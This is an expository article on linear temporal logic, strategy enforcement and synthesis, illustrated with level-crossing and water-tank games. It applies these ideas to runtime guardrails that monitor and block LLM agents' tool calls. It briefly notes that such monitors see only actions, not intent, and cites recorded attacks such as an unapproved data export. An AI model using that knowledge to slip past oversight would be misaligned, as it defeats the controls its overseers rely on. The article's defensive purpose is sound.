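# Synthesizing compliant strategies from temporal-logic specifications as runtime guardrails for autonomous agents

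## Traces, temporal logic and runtime guardrails

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that separates acceptable sequences of events from unacceptable ones. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known language for such formulas, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 as a way to verify programs. An algorithm can often compute behaviour that is guaranteed to satisfy such a formula, a task known as synthesis. The same computation can produce a guardrail, a component that monitors an autonomous agent while it runs and intervenes when the agent is about to break the specification. The agent may be a robot, a railway controller or, in much work from 2025 and 2026, a large language model (LLM) that acts by calling tools such as a payment service or a booking system.

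These agents need rules about sequences of actions because harm often isn't visible in any single action. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the examples of a deletion that is dangerous only because nobody approved it and a transfer that is dangerous because of where the agent found the payee. A typical rule-based filter refuses payments above some amount or limits the agent to permitted tools. It checks the pending call and perhaps a flag set earlier in the session. Programmers can extend such a filter to store more history, but then each policy becomes custom code that is hard to audit or reuse.

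### Rounds, atoms and traces

Take a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway line. Agent 1 operates the barrier and agent 2 drives the train. Time advances in rounds, and two yes-or-no facts describe each round: "up" is true if the barrier is raised, and "train" is true if the train is on the crossing. Logicians call such facts atomic propositions, or atoms. Agent 1 alone sets "up" and agent 2 alone sets "train". Both choose at the same moment, so neither knows the other's choice until the round is over. Four rounds might go like this:

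| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | yes | no | no | yes |
| train | no | no | yes | no |

A trace is a record of this sort, with one entry per round listing the atoms that were true. A crossing has no scheduled last round, so its traces are infinite, while a customer-service session eventually ends, so its trace is finite. In both cases, a history is the finite beginning of a trace, up to the present round.

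The crossing is a small instance of a framework for any number of agents, which Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues define in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*. Every atom belongs to exactly one agent, and the environment, if there is one, counts as another agent. The designer also sets the order of moves within a round by sorting the agents into groups that take turns, with all members of a group moving in parallel. If the train moved first at the crossing and the barrier second, agent 1 would know the train's position before choosing, and its history would end partway through a round.

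The same model applies to tool-calling agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each agent action one position in the trace and adds the tool's result to that position when it comes back. The agent controls the atoms about which tool it calls and with what arguments, while the environment controls those about tool results, user input and granted permissions.

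### The operators of LTL

An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a trace. An atom is true at a position if the trace lists it there, and "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) work as usual. Two operators refer to time:

- X φ ("next") is true at position n if φ is true at position n + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at position n if ψ is true at some position m, with m ≥ n, and φ is true at every position from n up to but not including m.

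The other operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, meaning that φ holds now or later. G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ holds now and at every later position. φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, meaning that φ must hold until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

The table translates one rule for each operator. The refund rule follows an example by Xiao and colleagues, and the rule for "next" comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026). The two booking rules are simplified from *MENTOR* by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), who built a component that sits between an LLM agent and its tools and makes the agent follow a written manual, here one for business travel.

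| Operator | Rule in plain language | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| X, next | After every tool call, check the output at the next step. | G (tool_call → X verify_output) |
| U, until | An approval must come, and no refund before it. | ¬refund U approval |
| F, eventually | Book the trip. | F booked |
| G, always | The barrier is never up while the train is on the crossing. | G ¬(up ∧ train) |
| W, weak until | No booking until the agent has checked the distance. | ¬booked W distance_checked |

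The G row is the rule for the level crossing.

A session with no approval and no refund breaks the refund rule, because U requires the approval to arrive. The session would comply if the rule used W instead. The distance rule, by contrast, is too permissive, because an agent can comply by doing nothing, or by checking the distance and stopping. Anand and colleagues therefore also require that a booking eventually succeed.

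The two until operators also do not enforce a strict "before". Both lift their restriction in the round when the awaited event occurs, so ¬refund U approval permits a refund in the same round as the approval. This cannot happen when each round holds a single tool call, but it can when several agents act at once. A designer who wants to exclude it has to write a stricter formula.

Atoms also carry no data. "Booked" does not record which trip, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would allow a booking for Toronto–Montreal. Anand and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate copy of the rule for each pair of cities. Kekatos and colleagues use a richer logic that can quantify over objects, so a rule can require that every destructive action on an object have an earlier approval for that same object. Most synthesis theory uses plain atoms, which are enough when the objects form a known finite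 list.

### When the trace ends

The definitions above assume that there is always a next round. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi studied LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over finite traces. Most work on tool-calling agents uses LTLf because an agent's session ends.

The two readings differ at the last position of a finite trace, where X φ is false for every φ because no next position exists. The rule G (tool_call → X verify_output) therefore forbids a session from ending on a tool call. A designer who finds this too strict can use the weak next operator, ¬X¬φ, which is true at the last position for every φ. The two operators are equivalent on infinite traces.

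"Eventually" also changes, to mean "before the trace ends". On an infinite trace, G F p requires p to be true infinitely often, while F G p requires p to become true at some point and stay true. On a finite trace, both formulas mean only that p is true in the last round. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that LTLf is less expressive than it looks, and the equivalence of these two formulas on finite traces helps explain why a designer cannot simply write specifications as they would in LTL.

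### Safety and liveness

Informally, a safety property rules out something bad, and a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Formally, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend into a trace satisfying the property. The crossing rule G ¬(up ∧ train) is a safety property because once the barrier has been up in a round when the train was on the crossing, no later round can make the trace satisfy the rule.

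A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, drivers at the crossing would want F up, which requires the barrier to rise at some point. Even if the barrier has been down for a thousand rounds, it could still rise in the next one, so no finite history can prove a violation.

Many useful rules combine safety and liveness, and every LTL formula is equivalent to a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". The refund rule ¬refund U approval splits into ¬refund W approval and F approval. A single refund before approval permanently violates the first part. The second can still be satisfied for as long as the session runs.

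Xiao and colleagues discuss the rule that a confirmation must follow each refund, G (refund → F confirmation). While a session runs, each formula has one of four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far, or violated so far. After a refund, the rule is violated so far, and their monitor cannot report a definite violation because the confirmation may still come. A confirmation changes the verdict to satisfied so far. The end of the session makes every verdict definite, so if the refund is still unconfirmed, the monitor can then report a violation.

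LTLf formulas can also describe infinite traces. In *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) define a safety property by requiring every finite prefix of the trace to satisfy the formula, and what they call a reachability property by requiring only that some finite prefix does. Nothing later in the trace can undo that success, so a reachability property is a natural way to state a task that an agent has to complete once.

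### Automata that read traces

To check a formula while events are still arriving, a program translates it into a deterministic automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of states, one of them the starting state. For each state and each possible round, meaning each combination of true and false atoms, there is exactly one next state. The automaton keeps no record of the past except the state it is in. For "no payment before approval", or ¬pay W approve, three states are enough:

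```
                     approve
  start → waiting ─────────────→ approved
             │
             │  pay, without approve
             ↓
          broken
```

The automaton stays in its current state in any round that matches no arrow. "Waiting" and "approved" are accepting states, so a finite trace that ends in either one satisfies the rule. "Broken" is a non-accepting state with no arrow leading out, so a trace that reaches it has permanently violated the safety property. An automaton for F approve needs only two states, "pending" and "done". "Pending" is also non-accepting, but an arrow leads from it to "done", so the trace can still satisfy the formula.

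Kekatos and colleagues ran rules of this type over recorded attacks on LLM agents. One recording contains a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and the deletion. With "delete" in place of "pay", the automaton above would stay in "waiting" for two calls, move to "approved" on the third and accept the fourth. The monitor they used, MonPoly, also raised no alarm. It raised one on a recording in which the agent exported data with no approval anywhere in the log.

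Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces satisfying it. The translation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but in practice the automata are often much smaller than this worst case suggests. Aminof and colleagues (2023) note that for DECLARE, a well-known catalogue of rule patterns for workflows, the automata grow only polynomially with the formula.

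Infinite traces have no final state, so acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. To accept a trace under G F up, for instance, the automaton must keep returning to a state that it enters only when the barrier is up. Every LTL formula has a deterministic automaton of this kind, and its size is again doubly exponential at worst.

### Guardrails

The LLM literature uses the word "guardrail" loosely. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses it for safety mechanisms that monitor and control what a model does, and describes one that blocks a tool call because the agent has not yet called the authentication tool. Kekatos and colleagues use it for the layer that decides at run time whether a proposed call may go ahead. For synthesis, a runtime guardrail is a component that follows the agent's moves and may report, block or replace them.

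Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, does all of this. It tests each proposed tool call before the tool runs. If the call would permanently violate a rule, the system blocks it, substitutes a safe alternative or passes the decision to a human, as the designer specified for that rule. It then removes the rejected call from the trace and sends the agent a short explanation, for example that it must check the policy before it issues a refund. Some rules concern a tool's result, which exists only after the tool has run. In these cases, ContrAgent can withhold a forbidden result from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool did.

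None of this requires access to the agent's internals. The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues read messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's reasoning. Xiao and colleagues write their rules over the tool interface, so the rules apply unchanged if the model is replaced. The strategy-space framework makes no assumption about how an agent decides, and explicitly allows for agents based on machine learning. Because guardrails of this kind check only conduct, they cannot detect that an agent has decided to make a forbidden payment until it proposes the call.

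### Checking, monitoring and constructing

An engineer can use the same formula before, during or after a run. In model checking, which is done before the run, the engineer describes the system as a finite graph of states and transitions, and an algorithm decides whether every run through the graph satisfies the formula. The algorithm builds an automaton for the negated formula, combines it with the graph and searches for a run that fits both. Any such run is a counterexample, and if there is none, the design satisfies the formula. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of LLM agents. In 15 of them, checking happens before execution, and most of those 15 need a finite workflow specified in advance. No such workflow exists when an LLM picks each tool call after reading the last result.

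A monitor needs no model of the agent. It checks a single run as it unfolds, and its verdict applies only to that run. It cannot check actions the agent has not yet generated. Dantas and colleagues distinguish monitors that only report a violation from those that intervene, though many papers call both "runtime monitoring". The monitor's automaton can also be run on a recorded trace after the session. An auditor can learn a good deal from this, but too late to prevent harm.

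Synthesis constructs a strategy from the formula. A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next move after every possible history, and it must satisfy the formula whatever the other agents do. At the level crossing, a monitor for G ¬(up ∧ train) can detect the round in which the barrier was up while the train was on the crossing. Preventing this violation is harder because agent 1 has to choose its move before it knows what agent 2 will do.

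## Why a compliant strategy is more than a compliant trace

A trace records one run, while a strategy also determines what the agent would have done if the others had acted differently. Whether agent 1 at the level crossing complies with G ¬(up ∧ train) therefore depends on every trace its strategy could produce. A dangerous strategy can still produce a safe trace if agent 2 happens to stay away.

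### Strategies and the traces they produce

The definitions below come from the strategy-space framework of Aminof and colleagues. P is a property, meaning a set of acceptable traces, such as all traces that satisfy an LTL formula.

- A strategy σ for an agent is a function from every history at which the agent must move to the move it makes. A move is a choice of true or false for each atom the agent controls.
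- A history or trace is consistent with σ if, at every point where the agent moved, it made the move that σ prescribes for the history up to that point.
- σ enforces P if every trace consistent with σ belongs to P. Enf(P) is the set of all the agent's strategies that enforce P.
- Cns(σ) is the set of traces consistent with σ. For a set S of strategies, Cns(S) contains every trace consistent with at least one strategy in S.

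The original definition of enforcement requires σ to achieve P against every combination of strategies for the other agents. This is equivalent to requiring σ to achieve P against every sequence of moves by those agents, because any such sequence could come from strategies that play fixed moves regardless of what the agent does.

A strategy is easiest to picture as a tree. The diagram shows two rounds of a careless strategy in which agent 1 raises the barrier unless the train was on the crossing in the previous round. The tree forks wherever agent 2 has a choice, and ✗ marks a round in which the barrier was up while the train was on the crossing.

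```
 round 0                         round 1

 up ──┬── no train ───── up ────┬── no train
      │                         └── train ✗
      │
      └── train ✗ ────── down ──┬── no train
                                └── train
```

A trace is a single path through this tree, continued forever. The top path obeys the rule in both rounds, but each of the other three paths contains a ✗, so the strategy does not enforce the rule.

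### Why a plan has to be a strategy

If the environment were fully predictable, an agent could plan by picking an acceptable trace and following its own list of moves from that trace. When an action can have more than one outcome, a fixed list may not be enough. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot whose "move" action in Room 1 may take it to Room 4 or leave it where it is. Suppose the robot carries a parcel that it may unload only in Room 4. The list "move, unload" produces an acceptable trace if the first move works, but if it fails, the robot unloads the parcel in Room 1. The strategy "move while in Room 1, unload once in Room 4" never unloads in the wrong place, although it delivers the parcel only if some attempt to move succeeds.

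Planning theory builds this distinction into its definitions. Di Stasio's lecture slides, *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications* (2024), treat a planning domain as a set of environment strategies, which are all the ways the world might respond to the agent over time. An agent strategy and an environment strategy determine exactly one trace. A plan is an agent strategy whose traces reach the goal against every environment strategy in the set.

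Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* that the environment's "strategy" means only that each new effect is a function of the history so far. The term does not imply that the environment has intentions.

### A safe trace that no safe strategy produces

Suppose that in each round at the crossing, agent 1 sets the barrier and agent 2 then decides whether the train enters. The infinite trace in which every round has the barrier up and no train satisfies G ¬(up ∧ train).

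Could a strategy that enforces the rule have produced it? Take any such strategy σ, and suppose that σ raises the barrier after some history h that is consistent with σ. Agent 2 could make exactly the moves recorded in h and then drive the train onto the crossing. The result would be a trace consistent with σ in which "up" and "train" are true in the same round, so σ would not enforce the rule after all. Every enforcing strategy must therefore keep the barrier down in all the traces it produces. (As a function, σ may still prescribe "up" after histories that it would never lead to, but this has no effect on what happens.) Keeping the barrier down forever does enforce the rule, whatever agent 2 does, so

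Cns(Enf(G ¬(up ∧ train))) = the set of traces that satisfy G ¬up.

Nothing in the formula mentions a permanently closed road. The closure follows from the formula together with the order of moves.

Cns(Enf(P)) is always a subset of P, and Aminof and colleagues (2025) call it the core of P. They show that a trace belongs to the core exactly when it satisfies P and, at every point along it, the agent still had a strategy that would enforce P from there on. The condition is necessary because a strategy that enforces P from the start continues to do so at every later point. It is sufficient because the agent can follow the trace for as long as the others do and, when they first depart from it, switch to a strategy that enforces P from that point.

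"Every point" has to include the moment just after the agent's own move. Agent 1 loses its guarantee when it raises the barrier, before agent 2 has chosen. If the train then stays away, agent 1 can keep the barrier down in all later rounds, so it always has an enforcing strategy between rounds. A check only between rounds would therefore accept the lucky trace. Aminof and colleagues also state their theorem for agents that move simultaneously, but that case needs an adjustment because a simultaneous round has no halfway point. Treating the agent as if it moved first gives the correct set.

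The gap between P and its core also occurs in office work. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes an expense process in which a traveller marks each claim as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler assesses customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones. In a small variation on this example, the paperwork is complete, the handler approves every customer-facing claim, and the manager may approve or reject internal ones. A traveller who marks a claim as internal and is reimbursed has produced a trace that meets the goal, but no strategy that guarantees approval marks the claim as internal. A conventional conformance check would pass this run because it only compares the recorded trace with the process model. De Giacomo and colleagues propose lifting such checks to the level of strategies, where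 this run would fail.

### Turn order and information

If the train instead moves first, agent 1 sees its position before setting the barrier. The strategy "raise the barrier exactly when there is no train" then enforces the rule, and the lucky trace is consistent with that strategy.

Every trace that satisfies the rule can be produced by a strategy that enforces it. Agent 1 copies the barrier's positions from the trace for as long as agent 2 copies the train's, and keeps the barrier down from the first round in which agent 2 deviates. Agent 1 sees the deviation in time to react, so this strategy enforces the rule, and it produces the trace if agent 2 never deviates.

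| Who moves first in each round | What agent 1 knows when it sets the barrier | Cns(Enf(rule)) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | The earlier rounds | Traces with the barrier always down |
| Neither (simultaneous) | The earlier rounds | Traces with the barrier always down |
| Agent 2 | The earlier rounds and the train's position now | Every trace that satisfies the rule |

The first two rows agree, even though agent 2 sees the barrier before moving in only one of them, because an enforcing strategy has to withstand every sequence of moves by agent 2. A driver who cannot see the barrier may still enter at the wrong moment by accident, so only agent 1's knowledge affects the result.

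For some formulas, the order of moves determines whether any strategy can enforce them. Take the stricter rule G (up ↔ ¬train), under which the barrier must be up exactly when there is no train. If agent 2 (the train) moves first, agent 1 can enforce this rule. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 can falsify the rule whatever agent 1 does, so Enf is empty.

Papers differ on the order in which the agent and environment move. In the 2018 paper by Aminof and colleagues, the environment goes first. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the agent goes first, so its first move depends only on the empty history. In the 2025 paper, all agents move at once and then the environment responds. A formula that is realizable in one setting can therefore become unrealizable when copied unchanged into another.

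The 2018 paper also gives an example of the same gap for the environment. The environment controls y and moves first, the agent controls x, and the formula y → x concerns only the first round. A trace that begins with both atoms true satisfies the formula. But every environment strategy that enforces it begins by making y false, because the agent could respond to a true y by making x false.

The specification should therefore include the turn order and what the controller can observe, along with the formula, and both must match the equipment. If the barrier controller reads a track sensor before it acts, a model in which the train moves first is reasonable. Without the sensor, a strategy that the controller cannot carry out would count as compliant under that model.

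The two table rows with different results both assume that agent 1 sees every completed round. De Giacomo and colleagues assume this of all their agents. Without this assumption, synthesis is undecidable in general when several agents have to cooperate and each sees only part of what has happened.

### One trace, many strategies

A trace shows how the agent responded to what the others did in one run, but not how it would respond to anything else. In the crossing with simultaneous moves, agent 1 makes one decision in round 0. Its decision in round 1 can depend on whether the train came in round 0, so a strategy must settle two cases for that round and four for round 2. Three rounds therefore contain seven decisions, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible strategies. One run shows three of the seven decisions, so 16 of the 128 strategies are still consistent with it. A ten-round run shows 10 decisions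 out of 1,023.

Suppose the train moves first. One strategy raises the barrier exactly when there is no train. Another does the same for a thousand rounds and then leaves the barrier up permanently. Only the first strategy enforces the rule, but no record of the first thousand rounds can distinguish them. A record with no violations shows only that some compliant strategy could have produced it. More runs help to the extent that the other agents behave differently in them, which exposes other branches of the tree.

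Evidence against an agent can be much stronger, because a single history that no compliant strategy could produce shows that the agent's strategy isn't compliant. A guardrail automaton checks for exactly such histories. For some liveness properties, such as F up (the barrier is eventually up), no finite history can provide this evidence, because a barrier that has stayed down so far may still rise.

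### The objection from harmless outcomes

In the lucky trace, the barrier was up but no train came, so nobody was hurt. A critic might say that only outcomes matter and that it is pedantic to call agent 1's conduct a breach.

Suppose two runs are identical until agent 1 raises the barrier, after which agent 2 holds the train back in one run and drives on in the other. Agent 1 had the same information and acted the same way in both. Any difference in the verdict on agent 1 would therefore come entirely from agent 2's choice, which agent 1 did not make and could not foresee. A guardrail also couldn't use a verdict based on outcomes, because it must allow or block the barrier's movement before there is any outcome.

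The critic has a better point about which moves enforcement treats as possible. An enforcing strategy must work against every move the model allows the other agents, however improbable. Raising the barrier is therefore as much a breach on a line with one train a week as on a busy one, and a compliant controller never raises it. This is impractical, but the remedy is to change the model, either by letting the controller see the train or by adding an assumption about when agent 2 may enter. Either change lets agent 1 raise the barrier for a reason it has at the time. How much blame an agent deserves for a breach that happens to turn out well is a separate question.

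### Logics of strategies and the detour through traces

Logics for describing strategies existed well before the work on strategy spaces. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever everyone else does. At the crossing, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬(up ∧ train) is true because agent 1 can keep the barrier down. ATL requires a strategy operator directly before each temporal operator, but the larger logic ATL* does not. Neither logic can name a strategy and refer back to it, so neither can directly state that every strategy enforcing the rule keeps the barrier down.

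Strategy Logic can express this statement because it has variables that range over strategies. The statement becomes: for every strategy x of agent 1, if x follows the rule against every strategy of agent 2, then x also keeps the barrier down against every strategy of agent 2. The logic can also describe a Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

This expressive power makes the logic computationally hard to work with. *Reasoning about Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2016) reports that satisfiability is undecidable, so no algorithm can tell for every formula whether some system makes it true. An earlier companion paper, *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), shows that model checking, which tests a formula against a given system, is decidable, but its running time is not bounded by any fixed stack of exponentials. Both papers also study a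 fragment that allows a single temporal goal for each block of strategy quantifiers. This fragment is still more expressive than ATL*, and both problems can be solved for it in doubly exponential time. The statement about the barrier does not have the fragment's form because it applies two goals to the same x.

In the strategy-space framework of Aminof and colleagues, specifications never mention an individual strategy, because an observer can see executions but not strategies. The designer writes a property of traces, Enf turns it into a set of strategies, and Cns turns that set back into traces. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) argues that strategies are conceptually the better way to think about an environment, but grants that trace-based specifications have well-understood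 languages such as LTL. Enf and Cns let the designer reason about strategies while still writing specifications in such a language.

It also simplifies the algorithms. Traces are sequences, which ordinary automata can read, but strategies are trees, so a procedure that reasons about them directly needs tree automata. When all agents move simultaneously, a designer could state the synthesis problem in Strategy Logic, but Aminof and colleagues calculate that the resulting algorithm would take exponentially more time than theirs. Strategy Logic would also need an extension to cover rounds that mix turn-taking with simultaneous moves. Their method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary LTL synthesis does, and no algorithm can avoid this.

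The framework gives up some expressive power in return. Cns puts all the traces "into one bag", in the 2025 paper's words, without recording which strategy produced which. Let S be the set of scripts for agent 1, the strategies that fix the barrier's position for every round in advance and ignore the train. Every trace fits some script, so Cns(S) contains all traces, just as it would if S contained all strategies. Therefore, no property of traces can single out the agents that ignore the train.

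However, if a designer defines a set of strategies as those that enforce P, going from the strategies to their traces and back gives the same set. A strategy that enforces P produces only traces in the core of P, so it also enforces the core. Conversely, a strategy that enforces the core also enforces P, because the core is part of P. For example, when agent 1 moves first at the crossing, the strategies that enforce G ¬(up ∧ train) are exactly those that enforce G ¬up.

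## How a strategy is constructed from a specification

In the level crossing example, a short argument was enough to find the strategies that enforce the rule, but larger specifications need an algorithm. Realizability is the problem of deciding whether any strategy enforces a formula φ, that is, whether Enf(φ) is non-empty, given who controls which atoms and who moves first. Synthesis is the problem of constructing one such strategy in a finite form that a machine can run, or reporting that none exists.

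Alonzo Church described the synthesis problem to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1962. He wanted to derive a digital circuit from a logical description of how its outputs should depend on its inputs. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969, and in 1989 Pnueli and Rosner settled how hard it is when the description is an LTL formula. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton.
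2. Turn the automaton into a game between the agent and the environment, which here includes all other agents.
3. Compute the winning region, the positions from which the agent can still enforce the formula.
4. If the starting position is in the winning region, choose a suitable move at each winning position.

### From formula to game

Formula progression is one way to build the automaton. After each round, it rewrites the formula into what must hold from the next round on. For example, a round without a refund leaves the refund rule G (refund → F confirmation) unchanged. A refund without a confirmation turns it into G (refund → F confirmation) ∧ F confirmation, because a confirmation is now outstanding. Further refunds change nothing until the next confirmation, which removes the added part. Only these two formulas appear, so the automaton has two states, "nothing outstanding" and "confirmation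 outstanding".

*Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds automata in which each state is a formula. The program merges formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic. This guarantees that the construction stops, because a formula has finitely many subformulas and there are only finitely many non-equivalent ways to combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

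The automaton becomes a game once each atom belongs to either the agent or the environment. The automaton's states are the game's positions. In each round, the agent sets its atoms, the environment sets the others, and the automaton's transition function δ gives the next position. The automaton has to be deterministic so that the two choices lead to exactly one position.

Everything after this depends on one operation, the controllable predecessor. For a set S of positions, CPre(S) contains the positions from which the agent can make sure that the next position is in S:

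CPre(S) = { q : there is an agent move Y such that, for every environment move X, δ(q, Y ∪ X) ∈ S }.

This definition applies when the agent moves first or at the same time as the environment. If the environment moves first, the quantifiers change places, so for every X there must be a Y. Duret-Lutz and colleagues support both orders, known as Moore semantics (the controller does not see the current input) and Mealy semantics (it does). One of their examples is a multiplexer, a component whose output must copy one of two inputs in the same round. It is realizable under Mealy semantics but not under Moore semantics, because the controller must see the current input to copy it. Whether the rule G (up ↔ ¬train) is realizable likewise depends on whether agent 1 sees the train first.

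### A safety game: the water tank

A water tank has a valve that lets water in. The water level must stay between 1 and 6. In each round the agent opens or closes the valve, and the environment then determines how much the level changes. The level rises by 0, 1 or 2 units if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed. Once the agent opens the valve, it must stay open for two rounds before the agent may choose again.

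The rule is G (1 ≤ level ≤ 6), where the comparison stands for a combination of atoms that encode the level. An automaton for this formula alone would need only the states "in range" and "broken", but whether the agent can keep obeying the rule also depends on the exact level and the valve. Each position of the game therefore records the level and whether the valve is free or must stay open for one more round. With six allowed levels and two valve states, twelve positions obey the rule.

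The algorithm starts with all the safe positions and repeatedly removes those where the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W₀ = Safe, and Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∩ CPre(Wₖ), until nothing changes.

In the first pass, the algorithm removes the positions at levels 5 and 6 with the valve committed. A committed valve has to stay open, so the level may rise by 2. That is harmless at levels 1 to 4, but level 5 may become 7 and level 6 may become 8. The algorithm keeps every position with the valve free. At levels 2 to 6, the agent can close the valve, since the level then falls by at most 1. At level 1, closing is unsafe, but opening leads to level 1, 2 or 3 with the valve committed, and all three positions are still in the set.

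The second pass checks the remaining ten positions against the smaller set. A committed valve at level 4 or below leads to a free valve at level 6 or below, which is still in the set. Level 1 with a free valve still leads only to committed positions at levels 1 to 3. The pass removes nothing, so the algorithm stops with ten winning positions.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
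| Valve free | winning | winning | winning | winning | winning | winning |
| Valve committed | winning | winning | winning | winning | losing | losing |

The result is a greatest fixpoint, meaning the largest set Z that satisfies Z = Safe ∩ CPre(Z). From any position in Z, the agent has a move that keeps the play in Z, so it can stay safe forever. If a position drops out in pass k, the environment can force a violation from there within k rounds.

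The algorithm builds a strategy by picking, at each winning position, one move that keeps the play in the winning region. One such strategy leaves the valve open if it is committed; if the valve is free, the strategy opens it at level 1 and closes it at every other level. Starting from level 1, the tank can reach at most 3 after the first open round and 5 after the second, and then the valve stays closed until the level is back at 1. Some positions have more than one safe move, and choosing a different one would give a different strategy.

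A controller that checks only one round ahead would fail. It would allow the valve to open at level 4, because the level cannot rise above 6 in that round. But the tank may then be at 6 with the valve due to stay open for another round. The winning region excludes that position, so the synthesized strategy never opens the valve at level 4.

Two passes were enough here, but a small change to a specification can make many more positions unsafe. Suppose the upper limit is 4 instead of 6. The first pass removes the committed positions at levels 3 and 4. That makes level 1 with a free valve unsafe, because opening the valve may lead to level 3 with the valve committed, and closing it may empty the tank. Level 2 then becomes unsafe because the level may fall to 1, and levels 3 and 4 follow in turn for the same reason. After five passes no positions are left, so the specification is unrealizable.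 The environment can force a violation from any position, although it may need five rounds from level 4 with a free valve.

### A finite machine for infinitely many histories

A strategy has to cover infinitely many histories, but the one above fits in one sentence because each move depends only on the current position, meaning the level and the state of the valve.

In general, the automaton reads the history and ends in some state, and a finite table gives the move for that state. Together they form a transducer, a finite-state machine that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. For the tank, the machine needs a reading of the level and one bit of memory for the valve. Synthesis tools can also convert the machine into a digital circuit, which is what Church had in mind.

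### Reachability games and LTLf

In a safety game the agent tries to stay inside a set forever. In a reachability game it tries to get into a set T once, and the algorithm grows the winning region outward from T:

W₀ = T, and Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ CPre(Wₖ), until nothing changes.

The result is a least fixpoint, the smallest set Z with Z = T ∪ CPre(Z). In LTLf synthesis, T is the set of accepting states of the automaton. The agent wins as soon as the history so far satisfies the formula, and it can stop there.

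Suppose the tank's goal is F (level ≥ 3), ignoring the limits on the level. W₀ contains the eight positions at levels 3 to 6. The first pass adds nothing, because the environment can respond to every open round by adding no water. The agent therefore cannot guarantee the goal from level 1 or 2. If an open round instead always adds 1 or 2 units, the first pass adds both positions at level 2, from which one open round suffices, and the second pass adds both positions at level 1. All twelve positions are then winning.

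The strategy must do more than keep the play in the winning region, which would be enough in a safety game. In the modified tank, an agent at level 2 with a free valve could close it. The level would then be 1 or 2, which is still in the winning region, and the agent could repeat this forever without reaching level 3. The strategy must therefore choose a move that leads to positions the algorithm added in an earlier pass, so that each round brings the play at least one step closer to T. Duret-Lutz and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of a strategy for these games by ruling out cycles.

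Both kinds of game can be solved efficiently once the game graph has been built. For reachability, an algorithm can work backwards from T and look at each edge a bounded number of times, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph.

### Games for the whole of LTL

Some formulas, such as G F up on infinite traces, are neither safety nor reachability properties. The usual solution is a parity game, in which each position has a number and the agent wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For G F up, positions that the play enters when the barrier is up get the number 2 and all others get 1. The algorithm nests least and greatest fixpoints, roughly one for each number. Nobody knows whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time, but the games that come from real specifications often use few numbers.

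Emerson-Lei games allow more flexible winning conditions than parity games. Positions carry colours, and the winning condition can be any Boolean combination of statements that a colour occurs infinitely often. For example, it can require that red occurs infinitely often and that blue occurs infinitely often only if green does too. Emerson-Lei automata can be smaller than parity automata for the same formula, but the resulting game is harder to solve.

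*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) extends the finite-trace methods to infinite traces. LTLf+ formulas combine statements that an LTLf formula holds on some, all, infinitely many, or all but finitely many prefixes of a trace. The prototype translates each LTLf component into an ordinary finite automaton and encodes the infinite-trace requirements in the game's winning condition. This avoids determinizing automata on infinite traces, long the difficult step in LTL synthesis. A second method in the paper splits the game into smaller Emerson-Lei games and solves them from the bottom up.

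### Where the two exponentials come from

Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTL and LTLf, so an algorithm can always finish in time doubly exponential in the formula's length n, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ), but no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every formula.

A short formula can need such a large automaton. In one example, the environment sends n-bit messages, one bit per round, and marks the last one. The formula requires the last message to match some earlier message bit for bit, and the formula's length grows only polynomially with n.

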